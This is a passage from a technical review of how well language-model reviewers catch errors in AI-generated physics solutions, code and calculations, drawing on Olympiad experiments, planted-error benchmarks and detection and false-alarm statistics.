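A solver that answered 207 °C would probably lose marks, and so would one that corrected its answer to 207 °C after a good objection. A wrong key can also distort how a model marks the working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues gave seven models 50 sound physics solutions, each alongside a wrong answer labelled as known to be correct. The share of solutions flagged was 58 percentage points higher than when the models were given the right answer. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models reported an error in the working, not just in the conclusion.

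### How well the same reviewer did when someone counted

Yeadon and colleagues also measured how well models review solutions already checked for errors, which PhysicsEval did not measure. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists annotated most of the solutions, two language models annotated all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the solutions, 107 had at least one error. Eight models then reviewed them without seeing the answer key, including Qwen3-32B, which was PhysicsEval's single reviewer and its filter.

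| Reviewer | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% |

These are only approximate detection and false alarm rates, because 24 of the 107 flawed solutions still reached the right answer. But Qwen3-32B flagged sound solutions almost as often as flawed ones. Of the 153 solutions it flagged, 47% had an error, compared with about 45% if it had flagged solutions at random.

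This may be why a single reviewer did not improve o4-mini's overall score in PhysicsEval. The comparison is imperfect, since the errors that strong solvers make on very hard questions are probably subtler than o4-mini's errors on textbook problems. Qwen3-32B may also do better as a filter, where it judges specific objections rather than finding errors itself. Still, these figures are a good reason not to assume that its objections in PhysicsEval were mostly right. The results for Fable 5 show that a much better reviewer now exists.

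### The cost of another attempt

Answering a problem takes one model call without review and two with the self-check. With three reviewers it can take six: one for the first solution, three for the reviews, one for the filter and one for the revision. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge the large amount of computing required, but they did not test a solver that used the same amount without reviewers, for example by solving each problem six times and giving its most common answer.

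The self-check comes closest to such a comparison because it gives the solver a second attempt without outside help. On easy problems, Phi-4's score rose from 84.4 to 94.4 with a self-check and to 94.7 with three reviewers, so the self-check alone achieved nearly all of the gain. Phi-4's initial score was also lower on easy problems than on medium ones, which suggests that its first answers were losing marks for something other than difficult physics. The reviewers do seem to have helped on hard problems, where Phi-4 gained 7.5 points with them and 3.3 with the self-check.

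*PACE* (2026) pools 516 configurations with several agents from nine studies in other fields and finds that on average they did slightly worse than the studies' baselines, by 0.026. The figure doesn't apply directly to PhysicsEval, because one study with especially poor results supplied 180 of the configurations and not all of the 516 are reviewer systems. It still shows that a gain over a single attempt isn't enough to justify the extra agents.

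### MoRA: a different corrector for each kind of error

Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier system, MoRA, in *Improving Physics Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Mixture of Refinement Agents*. They counted correct final answers and reported how often MoRA corrected each kind of error. The solvers were Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B. Both models are now well behind current ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

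GPT-4o was the reviewer. Without seeing the answer key, it checked whether the solver had answered the right question with the given values, whether the physics was right, and, by running code, whether the calculations were right. The solver's own model then made the corrections, with a separate procedure for each kind of error:

- For a misreading, it reread the problem and solved it again.
- For a wrong concept, it wrote a search query and looked up the right formula in a physics database.
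- For an arithmetic error, it wrote a Python program for the faulty step and used the output.

Misreadings of the problem were corrected first and arithmetic errors last, because fixing the arithmetic is of little use if the solution answers the wrong problem. The process repeated until GPT-4o flagged no more errors or a limit was reached.

On PhysicsQA, a set of 370 high-school problems, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 70.1% for Llama and from 54.6% to 70.6% for Gemma. These gains are much larger than those in PhysicsEval, but the reviewer, GPT-4o, scored 79.5% on the same problems by itself. Using GPT-4o to solve the problems directly would have produced more right answers.

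| Errors corrected on PhysicsQA | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| Misreading | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| Wrong concept | 46.9% | 48.7% |

Arithmetic errors were the easiest to correct and wrong concepts the hardest. The figures for misreadings mean little because the samples were so small, with four of six problems corrected for Llama and five of eight for Gemma. MoRA corrected every misreading on some of the other problem sets, but some of those sets had only one or two.

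The correction rates also look better than the final results. Multiplying them by the number of errors of each kind gives a gain of about 25 percentage points in PhysicsQA accuracy for each solver, assuming that every correction led to a right answer and no right answers were lost. The actual gains were 13 and 16 points. Some corrected solutions may have contained other errors, or the system may have changed some right answers to wrong ones. Jaiswal and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate, which would help to settle this.

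Concepts were still the hard part two years later, when *Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used the same three kinds of error to train four small models. During training, GPT-4o compared each solution with the reference solution and gave feedback on the first error. The share of wrong answers with a calculation error fell clearly for three of the four models. For Phi 3.5 Mini, one of the three, it fell from 57% to 24%, while the share with a wrong concept rose from 51% to 57%. Models could look up the right principle and still misapply it, and feedback that missed the real fault could lead to new errors.

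## Reviewers at the 2025 Physics Olympiad

The International Physics Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students. Several teams have run solvers with reviewers on its July 2025 theory exam. The official marking scheme divides the exam into about 200 small steps, so graders can see where a solution goes wrong. People graded the solutions in two of the experiments below.

### Three problems in linked parts

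The exam has three problems worth 10 points each. *Physics Supernova* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different group from PRBench, gives the problems' topics and the score a contestant needed to place in the top 10%.

| Problem | Topics | Top-tenth score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hydrogen atom, rotation and mass of galaxies, a modified theory of gravity | 9.0 |
| 2 | Tubes in a liquid, and a clock that draws its energy from changes in air pressure | 5.0 |
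| 3 | Champagne bubbles: how they grow, the sound they make, the popping cork | 8.0 |

Problems 1 and 3 also require measurements from graphs. Half of the gold medallists scored above 22.8 on the theory exam, and the best contestant scored 29.2.

Each problem has about a dozen sub-problems, and the later ones often start from earlier results. In Problem 2, for example, C.3 begins with the formula found in C.2. If that formula's sign is wrong, a solver can do everything in C.3 correctly and still describe the wrong motion. Yichen Huang (2026; not the Huang of the iron study) adds in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that an early error also misleads the model, because its earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. Scores can therefore vary a lot between runs.

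The solver's score also depends on how it receives the problem. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, gave four models either a whole problem at once or one sub-problem at a time. The models scored higher with one sub-problem at a time in all 16 comparisons across four physics and chemistry olympiads. On the international physics exam, this method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 24.2 to 27.3 without any reviewer. That gain is larger than any the reviewers below achieved on this exam.

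### A reviewer told to expect an error

Physics Supernova is an agent with two main tools, one that reads values from graphs and one that reviews solutions. The reviewer receives the solution, the agent's notes and the original problem, and replies with a written critique. The agent decides when to use each tool. The agent and both tools run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model is reviewing its own solutions.

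The reviewer's instructions are to be extremely critical and to look for wrong signs, inconsistent dimensions and numerical mistakes. They include the sentence "The worker's answer contains some error, so you must check and point it out," whether or not the answer has an error.

A reviewer that followed this instruction literally would object to every solution, so its false alarm rate would be 100%. With the earlier illustrative values for repair and spoiling, review would do harm when accuracy exceeded 70%, instead of 93%.

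We don't know how close the real reviewer came to this, because Qiu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised, how many errors it found or how many answers changed after an objection. The full system did earn full marks in all five runs on the hydrogen atom, the easiest part of the exam, so any false alarms there did not lower its score.

The ablation shows the combined effect. Human graders, some of them former Olympiad medallists, marked five runs of each version. The figures after ± are standard deviations across those runs.

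| Version | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9.02 ± 0.11 | 6.08 ± 0.77 | 8.40 ± 0.27 | 23.5 ± 0.8 |
| Without graph reader | 8.58 ± 0.19 | 5.98 ± 0.54 | 8.26 ± 0.24 | 22.8 ± 0.6 |
| Without reviewer | 8.62 ± 0.16 | 5.54 ± 0.61 | 8.26 ± 0.15 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.46 ± 0.16 | 5.30 ± 0.99 | 7.66 ± 0.51 | 21.4 ± 1.1 |

Removing the reviewer costs 1.1 points. With only five runs per version, the standard error of this difference is

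√(0.8²/5 + 0.6²/5) ≈ 0.45 points

The difference is about two and a half standard errors. If the reviewer had no effect, a difference this large would appear a little less than one time in 20. The reviewer probably helped, but the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two points.

It is also unclear how the reviewer helped. Only the 0.40-point gain on Problem 1 clearly exceeds the noise; the gains on Problems 2 and 3 are each about one standard error. Problem 1 depends most on accurate measurement, and the reviewer is instructed to remind the agent to use the graph reader for every measurement. The score on Problem 1 falls to 8.62 without the reviewer and to 8.58 without the graph reader. We would expect this pattern if the reviewer helped on Problem 1 mainly by sending the agent back to the graph.

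Such a reminder could easily add a few tenths of a point. One graph shows three peaks, at 0.03, 0.15 and 0.26 MHz. When Gemini read the graph directly, it put the first peak at 0.04 or 0.05 MHz and the last at 0.28 MHz, with an average error of 0.015 MHz. The graph reader cut the average error to 0.004 MHz. Putting the reminder in the agent's own instructions would show how much of the gain depends on having a reviewer.

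Other systems with reviewers made similar gains on this exam, but their scores are even weaker evidence of the reviewer's effect. *P1-VL* (2026) describes a physics model that can run inside PhysicsMinions, a system with one group of agents for images, one for solving and one for review. According to Huang, the model scored 21.0 alone and 22.1 inside the system. An earlier version that could not see images rose from 21.2 to 23.2 with the system. Both comparisons add the whole system at once, and a language model did the grading. *SciAgent* reached 25.0, also with verification as one of several parts.

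### Merging solutions instead of reviewing one

Huang's agent of March 2026 has no separate reviewer. It runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, and handles each sub-problem of Problem 2 as follows:

1. The model writes four solutions independently.
2. It reads the first two together, looks for errors in both and writes a corrected solution. It does the same with the other two.
3. It merges the two corrected solutions into one in the same way.
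4. Only this final solution goes into the record that the model reads for the next sub-problem.

The last step keeps an error in one solution from spreading through the rest of the problem. For Problems 1 and 3, Huang used two solutions per sub-problem and added a component that measures each quantity on a graph three times and takes the median. The model could use Python only for these measurements, since Huang found its arithmetic reliable enough without it.

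The agent ran five times on each problem, and Huang gave every solution full marks. His grading was slightly more generous than the official scheme, which gives 0.2 points for describing how fast stars orbit very near to and very far from the centre of a galaxy. Some solutions left this out, but Huang did not deduct the points because the question doesn't require it.

### A force with the wrong sign

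The final solutions were right, but some of the solutions that went into them were not. The most common error concerned the clock in Problem 2. Sub-problem C.2 asks for the force on a mass that has moved a small distance X from its central position. The answer is

T = +kX, with k = 4·S_b·S_c·ρg/(S_b + S_c)

Here S_b and S_c are the cross-sections of two containers, ρ is the density of the liquid and g is the acceleration due to gravity. All four are positive, so k is too. If the mass moves right, the force pushes it further right, as gravity does to a ball at the top of a hill.

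Five of the 20 solutions to C.2 gave T = −kX instead of T = kX. The wrong sign makes T a spring force, which pulls the mass back to the centre. If no other force acted, the mass would swing back and forth instead of moving away from the centre faster and faster. The two formulas have the same units and magnitude, so neither a dimensional check nor a magnitude check can distinguish them.

In five of the 20 solutions to C.3, the model added the same minus sign while copying the formula from C.2, which was correct in the record each time. Huang suspects that training caused the error, because most textbook forces proportional to displacement act like springs. This is plausible, but he did not test it.

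Whenever the model merged a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, the result had the right sign.

### How likely are two wrong solutions?

One in four solutions was wrong on each of these sub-problems. If the errors were independent, both solutions in a pair would be wrong 1 time in 16, and all four would be wrong 1 time in 256. If the model always keeps the right sign when at least one solution has it, the merged answer would be wrong only when all four solutions are. For comparison, a majority vote among five such solutions would be wrong about 10% of the time.

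Huang estimates that a cheaper agent with only two solutions per sub-problem would get a perfect score on Problem 2 about 90% of the time. He has too little data to confirm this, but the estimate is close to the calculated chance that neither C.2 nor C.3 gets two wrong solutions, which is (15/16)², or 88%.

A shared habit can make these odds much worse. Suppose something in the record triggers the spring habit in half of all runs. In those runs, each solution has an even chance of being wrong, and in the others every solution is right. The overall error rate is still one in four, but both solutions in a pair are now wrong 1 time in 8, and all four are wrong 1 time in 32, eight times as often as before. Something like this could happen because all four solutions in a run start from the same record.

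The habit can also be stronger on other questions. If it made 75% of solutions wrong, all four solutions to a question would be wrong almost a third of the time. Merging also would not have helped on the questions in the Yale audit where every attempt made the same mistake. A later section gives evidence on how often different models share errors.

Huang doesn't say whether any pair contained two wrong solutions. If the five wrong solutions to each of the two sub-problems were spread at random over ten pairs, the chance of at least one pair with two wrong solutions is about 73%. If there was such a pair, the agent recovered anyway, either by finding the error without a right solution for comparison or by removing it in the second merger.

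### Is comparing easier than judging?

Huang thinks the agent succeeded because finding the wrong one of two conflicting solutions is easier than deciding whether a single solution is wrong. He has a good case, because if two solutions agree until one has +kX and the other −kX, the disagreement shows where to look and that at least one of them is wrong. The reviewer of a single solution has to check every line, and there may be no error to find. A reviewer that expects an error may object to a correct line, and Physics Supernova's instructions encourage this.

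However, the advantage exists only when the solutions conflict. Two solutions with the same wrong sign would seem to confirm each other, and a model merging them might well check them less carefully than it would check a single solution. Even when two solutions disagree, both can be wrong.

Huang's data do not test the claim directly. The ten wrong solutions to C.2 and C.3 could have led to at most ten mergers of a right solution with a wrong one. In each merger, the model also wrote a new solution, so it may have solved the problem again instead of comparing the two. A new attempt gets the sign right three times in four, so ten new attempts would all get it right about 6% of the time. Merging therefore probably works better than trying again. To find out whether merging works better than reviewing, someone would have to show the model the same ten wrong solutions one at a time, mixed with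 right ones, and count its objections.

### Had the model seen the exam?

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, seven months after the exam. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but Huang points out that this date usually refers to the first stage of training and that later stages may use newer material. He therefore advises caution about the perfect scores. The frequent wrong signs suggest that the model had not simply memorised the solutions. Still, a model that had seen the right formula in training might recognise it more easily in a pair.

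The same model does almost as well without merging. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one sub-problem at a time and scored 29.45 on the 2025 exam, slightly more than the best human contestant. That would leave about half a point for a reviewer or a merger to gain. The score is approximate because a language model graded the answers. In a calibration test on older answers, the automatic graders' totals were within one point of those given by Olympiad medallists.

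Exposure to the exam can't explain all such scores, because Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025 and scored 28.0 on the Olympiad exam of July 2026. With scores this high, Olympiad problems now leave little room to measure what a reviewer adds to a strong solver. Medallists who graded the answers in *ScienceArena* often traced the remaining failures to misread figures or to inconsistency over a long problem. A reviewer that reads only text would miss the misread figures.

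### Mistakes in the official exam

Before the test, Huang had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the exam and its official solutions, then checked the model's objections himself. He confirmed three errors and found no public mention of them.

One is in a graph of orbital speed v against distance r from the centre of a galaxy. The mass inside a distance r is v²r/G, where G is the gravitational constant. This mass can't shrink as r grows, because that would require negative mass further out. But the speed on the graph falls so fast that the calculated mass does shrink. The question asks for the mass of the central region, and a contestant who read the curve correctly at a small distance could get a value outside the official 25% tolerance.

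Another graph in the same problem has a reversed frequency axis. A diagram shows gas moving away from the Sun, which lowers the frequency of its radio waves, but the graph shows the frequency rising. A second researcher, Lin Yang, confirmed this error.

The third is a slip in the official solution to Problem 3, in a formula for the length h:

| | Formula for h |
|---|---|
| Official | (3t²/2a⁴) · √(σ³/(ρ³g)) |
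| Corrected | 3σ²t²/(2a⁴ρ²g) |

Here t is a time, a is a length, σ is the surface tension and ρ is the density of the liquid. The units in the official formula cancel, so it gives a pure number where it should give a length. A dimensional check would have caught this error. The official numerical value is correct because whoever calculated it used the right formula.

Huang corrected the graph's axis and adjusted the marking scheme before running his agent, so its exam differed slightly from Physics Supernova's. The review shows that the model can find real errors in expert work, but Huang does not say how many of the model's objections to the official material were mistaken.

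### Reviewing one step at a time

A reviewer that reads a long solution in one go may skim over a doubtful step. *LOCA-R* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this on the theory exam of the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad, which has seven problems worth 320 points in total. Its system first restates the problem as a list of symbols, conditions and goals. It then writes the solution in small steps and splits each step into a principle, such as a law of physics, and a derivation that applies it.

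One reviewer checks the principle of each step and another checks the derivation. When checking a step, both assume all earlier steps are correct, so one error does not stop them from examining the rest. The solver receives all the objections at once and revises its solution, and the cycle repeats.

These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Method | Score out of 320 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 282 |
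| Ordinary self-check | 288 |
| Physics Supernova | 292 |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no review | 302 |
| LOCA-R, whole solution reviewed at once | 302 |
| LOCA-R, simpler instructions for reviewers | 302 |
| LOCA-R, ordinary revision instead of structured steps | 308 |
| LOCA-R, complete | 313 |

The best human contestant scored 204. The complete system also outscored the model alone for each of three other models, by 11 points for GPT-5, 35 for Doubao Seed 1.6 and 48 for o3.

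The evidence for step-by-step review is weaker than these totals suggest. Reviewing the whole solution at once lowered the score by 11 points: it lost six points on each of two problems and gained one on another. Jian and colleagues report only one score per version, so luck on those two problems could explain the difference. Worked examples without any review did as well as LOCA-R with whole-solution review.

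One plasma problem shows how checking a single step can catch an error. The solver assumed that it could ignore the ions' inertia. The step reviewer compared two frequencies from the problem's data. The system oscillates at 1,000 MHz, while a proton in the given magnetic field circles at about 15 MHz. The ions are far too slow to follow such rapid changes, so their inertia matters. A reviewer that saw the same solution as a whole approved the step as a standard approximation.

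Checking more steps, like adding reviewers, creates more chances for false alarms. If each of the two reviewers independently objected to 1% of correct steps, a correct 25-step solution would draw at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Jian and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers objected to correct steps. The high final score suggests that even if there were many such objections, they rarely ruined a solution.

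A valid objection ruined one solution. The problem concerned an asteroid that gives off heat and recoils from its own radiation. The solver's formula for the recoil force had a minus sign because the force points opposite to the radiation. The reviewer objected that the solver had not justified the formula. In its revision, the solver added a missing factor of 2/3 but dropped the minus sign, and later reviews did not catch the missing sign.

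The solver also made an arithmetic error on the same problem. It gave 4 × (5.67×10⁻⁸) × 177.5³ as 1,266, when the result is about 1.27. Jian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro usually calculated this product correctly when they asked for it alone. When they asked it to check all the calculations in the step, it got 1,269 and called the difference from 1,266 minor. It then approved the conclusion that the recoil has a stronger effect on iron asteroids than on stony ones. With the correct value, the solver's own formula gives an effect about 13 times stronger on the stony ones.

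## Planted errors: what a reviewer finds when the mistake is known

None of the Olympiad experiments gives a detection rate, because that would require finding every error in the solutions. Finding them all is slow, and careful readers disagree about where the errors are. Physicists and a pair of language models separately looked for the first wrong step in the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. When both the physicists and the models found an error in a solution, they named the same step only 51% of the time.

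Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting a mistake, called a *planted error*, into some copies of correct work. They then know which copies are wrong and where, so they can calculate a reviewer's detection and false alarm rates directly.

### Four defects in a building guide

Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, planted errors in a solver's instructions. Their agents write a program that simulates an electrode for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, using a written guide that supplies the equations, parameters and numerical methods. The agents build the program in five stages of increasing complexity and stop after each one so that a person can inspect the plots.

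The researchers made four copies of the guide with one defect each and kept an unaltered copy as a control. Claude Opus 4.8 built the model once from each copy. They told it to follow the guide exactly, consult no other file and log every error or discrepancy it noticed, but did not tell it that there was a defect. A defect counted as detected only if Claude identified it in the log, named the affected relation and proposed a correction.

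| Defect | Symptom | Contradiction in the guide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The run failed | Yes | Resolved unaided |
| Wrong unit in a formula for gas diffusion | Values 30 times too large | Yes | Resolved unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The solver's matrix became singular | None the agent could find | Resolved after a human hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion in a porous material | Almost none | No | Never detected |

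The sign and unit errors each left two clues. With the sign reversed, the equations had no solution, and another passage of the guide gave the same flux with the opposite sign. The wrong unit produced implausibly large values and didn't fit the constant in the formula. The missing term caused an equally obvious failure, but no other passage pointed to the cause, and the agent needed a hint.

For the fourth and most instructive defect, Castro and colleagues removed a correction from every equation, example and derived number in the guide, which left the guide consistent with itself. The correction accounts for dissolved substances spreading more slowly through a porous material than in open liquid, because they have to wind around the solid parts. The calculation converged at every stage, and electric charge balanced almost exactly. But one check gave a voltage drop at the very bottom of the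 expected range. The agent dismissed this as a result of the model's high conductivity, which the same error had inflated.

Fitting the model to measurements then hid most of the error. The agent adjusted the *exchange current density*, which sets how fast the reaction runs, until the calculated currents matched the measured ones. The model reproduced the data, but its exchange current density was 41% below that of every other build. A comparison with an independent model could reveal the error, unlike a comparison with the data used in the fit. The researchers had an independent model in the commercial program COMSOL, which had already exposed silent errors in the guide. More builds from the same faulty guide would probably have shared the error and agreed with each other.

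Castro and colleagues conclude that detection depended on whether the guide contradicted itself. In their four cases, however, the two defects that the agent resolved unaided each involved both a contradiction and a visible symptom, so the effects can't be separated. An accident during development suggests that a contradiction alone is not enough. An early guide gave two formulas for diffusion in the liquid that differed by a factor of 3.54, and none of the agents mentioned the conflict. One found it only after a person told it to compare two builds with different currents. The agents may look for contradictions mainly when something has already gone wrong.

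Four planted defects are enough to show that a physics error can pass every internal check, but too few to give a useful detection rate. Two of the four were resolved unaided, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, and a single control build provides almost no information about false alarms. Repeating the runs could also change the outcomes. When the same sign error arose on its own in five of six early builds, some agents found the cause, while others needed a person to suggest checking the sign.

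### A failed run and a flipped sign

Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Solver to System*, ran a larger test in which agents reviewed finished programs. They collected 32 short Python simulators of heat flow, waves, fluid flow and Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shocks form. They paired each simulator with a faulty copy that had a flipped sign, a spurious term or a disabled numerical operation. The faulty copies run without crashing, but their output typically grows without limit, oscillates or becomes "not a number".

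Each program also came in four versions that differ only in wording: one with its original comments, one with no comments, one with comments from a different kind of simulator, and one with meaningless variable names. That makes 128 valid and 128 faulty programs.

The reviewers were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each with two settings for how much it reasons before answering. A reviewer first judged a program by reading it, and could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analysing the output, before giving a final verdict.

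All four combinations of model and setting flagged between 94% and 97% of the faulty programs. They differed much more in how often their explanations named a real defect. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 named none of the real defects in 31% of the cases it had flagged correctly. Counting only detections that name a real defect lowers its detection rate from 94% to about 65%. Gemini 3.7 named at least one real defect every time. Another language model graded the explanations, and its judgment of whether an explanation named a real defect matched a human expert's in 19 of 20 cases.

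The weaker model also raised many more false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 did not use reasoning and the code contained misleading comments, it accepted only 25% of the valid programs after running them. Gemini 3.7 with more reasoning had an overall accuracy of about 95%, which implies that it flagged about 7% of valid programs.

A reviewer can notice a failure without finding its cause, as happened with one simulator of Burgers' equation. The quantity in each grid cell should change by inflow minus outflow, but the faulty program used outflow minus inflow. Gemini 2.5, without reasoning, ran the program, saw "not a number" values and correctly called it invalid. But it blamed the calculation of the shock's speed, which was the same in the valid program. A solver acting on that objection would rewrite a correct line and leave the sign error in place. Gemini 3.7 found the sign error by reading the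 code, then ran the program to record when the solution blew up.

Running a program can also mislead a strong reviewer. Gemini 3.7, on its higher reasoning setting, approved a wave simulator with a spurious force in it. It found that saved values matched the values it expected, but the behaviour it was testing came from the faulty simulator itself. A test against a conservation law would have been independent of the program. For example, the total energy of a wave with no outside force or friction should stay constant.

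In a separate test, eight open-weight models compared four descriptions of the same system: the code, the equations, a summary in words and the numerical output. Either all four agreed or exactly one was wrong. The models noticed an error much more often in the output of a broken simulator than in the code that caused it. They reported a disagreement in 88% of cases with faulty output and 63% of cases with faulty code, but also in 47% of cases where all four agreed.

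### What planted errors leave out

In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) favours planted-error tests but lists several weaknesses, one of which is that algebra alone can reveal a crude error. If one line has x + y and the next has x − y, a reviewer can object without knowing what either symbol means. Abram recommends errors that are consistent throughout but physically wrong, such as a formula applied outside its range of validity. The missing porous correction, the one error the agent never found, is of this kind.

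The instructions also matter. A reviewer told that a paper contains an error only has to search for it, while one asked whether the paper is correct also has to decide whether to object at all. Abram considers the second task far harder and far more realistic. Physics Supernova's reviewer got the easier instruction. Castro and colleagues didn't mention any defect to their agent. Berman and colleagues told their reviewers that the program could be invalid, but not that it was.

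Scoring is also difficult because the original work may already contain mistakes. A reviewer that finds one deserves credit, but an automatic scorer will count it as a false alarm. If a language model plants the errors, someone also has to check that each change made the text wrong.

Yeadon and colleagues add that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make. Castro and colleagues addressed this by reproducing four errors that had arisen during their own work. These errors are realistic, but reproducing them doesn't show how common each one is.

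### Three hundred radiotherapy and imaging calculations

The largest of these tests in physics calculation is in *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), which covers the work of hospital physicists, such as calibrating a radiotherapy beam or designing the shielding of a treatment room. Most reviewer models checked 150 correct calculations and 150 with one planted error each, once with a colleague's full worksheet and once with only the final result. The two most expensive models checked half as many.

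| Reviewer | Worksheet: errors detected | Worksheet: false alarms | Result only: errors detected | Result only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 1% | 99% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Five of the 12 models detected at least 96.7% of the errors with at most 4% false alarms in both formats. But most of the errors were large, with 85% changing the result by 5% or more. A rule that flags any result outside the usual range, without calculating anything, would catch 37% of the errors with 5% false alarms.

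Several of the weaker reviewers did worse when the working was hidden. A reviewer that sees only a result has to recalculate the quantity, and if it makes a mistake, it will object to a correct number. All 16 of Sonnet's false alarms on results came with a wrong correction.

High averages can also hide a blind spot. Nusrat followed up one error, a missing distance correction in the calculation of how long to run a beam. The machine's output is calibrated at a distance of 100 + d centimetres from the source, where d is the depth at which the dose peaks, but the treatment is planned for a point at 100 centimetres. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the dose rate at the closer point is higher by a factor of

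((100 + d)/100)²

For d = 1.5 cm, this factor is 1.03. Leaving it out gives the patient 3% too much radiation, and up to 6.5% too much at higher beam energies. Every number in the faulty worksheets follows correctly from the formula as written, so rechecking the arithmetic doesn't reveal the omission.

Nusrat tested six models on 20 versions of this calculation. The three strongest caught the omission in all 20 worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had detected 99% of the errors in the main test, caught it in 3. It also left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it was given only the results, it therefore accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 right ones.

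Reviewers sometimes accepted work that lacked a correction they had applied in their own calculations. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that lacked it. Claude Opus 5.5 applied it in all 20 of its own but accepted 6 wrong results when it saw no working. Nusrat chose this error because models had struggled with it in the main test, so these counts don't show how common such failures are.

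Precision, the share of objections that are justified, is also much higher in the main test than it would be in a hospital, where few calculations are wrong. When half the results are wrong, about 96% of Opus 5.5's objections to results are justified. If only 100 of 10,000 results were wrong, it would flag about 99 of those and about 400 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about one objection in five would be justified.

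Reviewers do worse on errors that solvers made themselves than on planted ones. Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions to the Humanity's Last Exam questions described earlier, whereas its successor Fable 5.1 flagged all 75 faulty worksheets in MedPhysBench. The eight reviewers that Yeadon and colleagues tested on the exam solutions flagged 62% of the flawed ones on average, but named the first wrong step in only 26% of all flawed solutions. GPT-6.1 Sol named the first wrong step in every faulty MedPhysBench worksheet it flagged. The exam questions are harder and most of the reviewers tested on them were weaker, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from planting the errors.

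### Errors in astrophysics papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics preprints, with four errors in each altered copy. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as a conflict between methods and results. They ranged from subtle, such as a flipped sign in a minor term, to blatant, such as an equation with impossible dimensions.

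The simplest prompt was to write a journal referee's report, with no mention of errors, so it is close to the realistic task that Abram describes. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A prompt with 978 lines of detailed instructions raised the figures for Opus and Gemini to 53.3% and 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's.

| Reviewer, detailed instructions | Mathematics | Numbers | Citations | General | All |
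|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 58.1% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with code and web access | 71.4% | 91.1% | 26.7% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical | 73.8% | 80.0% | 46.7% | 82.2% | 70.6% |

Being able to run code helped the agent with mathematics and numbers, but only when the prompt led it to do so. With the one-sentence prompt, the same agent wrote no scripts and found 28.8% of the errors. It never downloaded a cited paper under either prompt, although it could have. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to read the cited papers, which probably explains its lead on citations. It also combines models from three companies, so its overall lead doesn't show that its design is better.

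The unaltered papers show that Abram's worry about scoring is justified. Skepthical raised 106 objections to them, and a panel of models and automatic checks judged only 3 (2.8%) to be clearly false. A scorer that counted every objection as a false alarm would have recorded 106. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% judged false across the stronger systems. These judgements are uncertain because the only human check covered one paper and examined detections, not false alarms.

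Detection rates from different tests are hard to compare because experimenters decide how difficult the errors are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy that the benchmark was saturated immediately, and making the errors harder required deleting passages as well as altering them. *FLAWS* (2025) has 713 examples of papers with an error that undermines a key claim. The best model, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

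## Reviewers that approve wrong work

A solver's own error may well be harder for a reviewer to catch than a planted one, because a reviewer that learned the same wrong formula as the solver will take the mistake for correct work. The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. The two main studies in this section cover software tasks and medical images. They help explain why reviewers approve wrong work, but their rates may not hold for physics calculations.

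### What became of the self-check

By 2023, several groups had reported large gains from self-checks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In the earlier experiments, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model never had a chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the key and without it:

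| Solver and questions | No self-check | Key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
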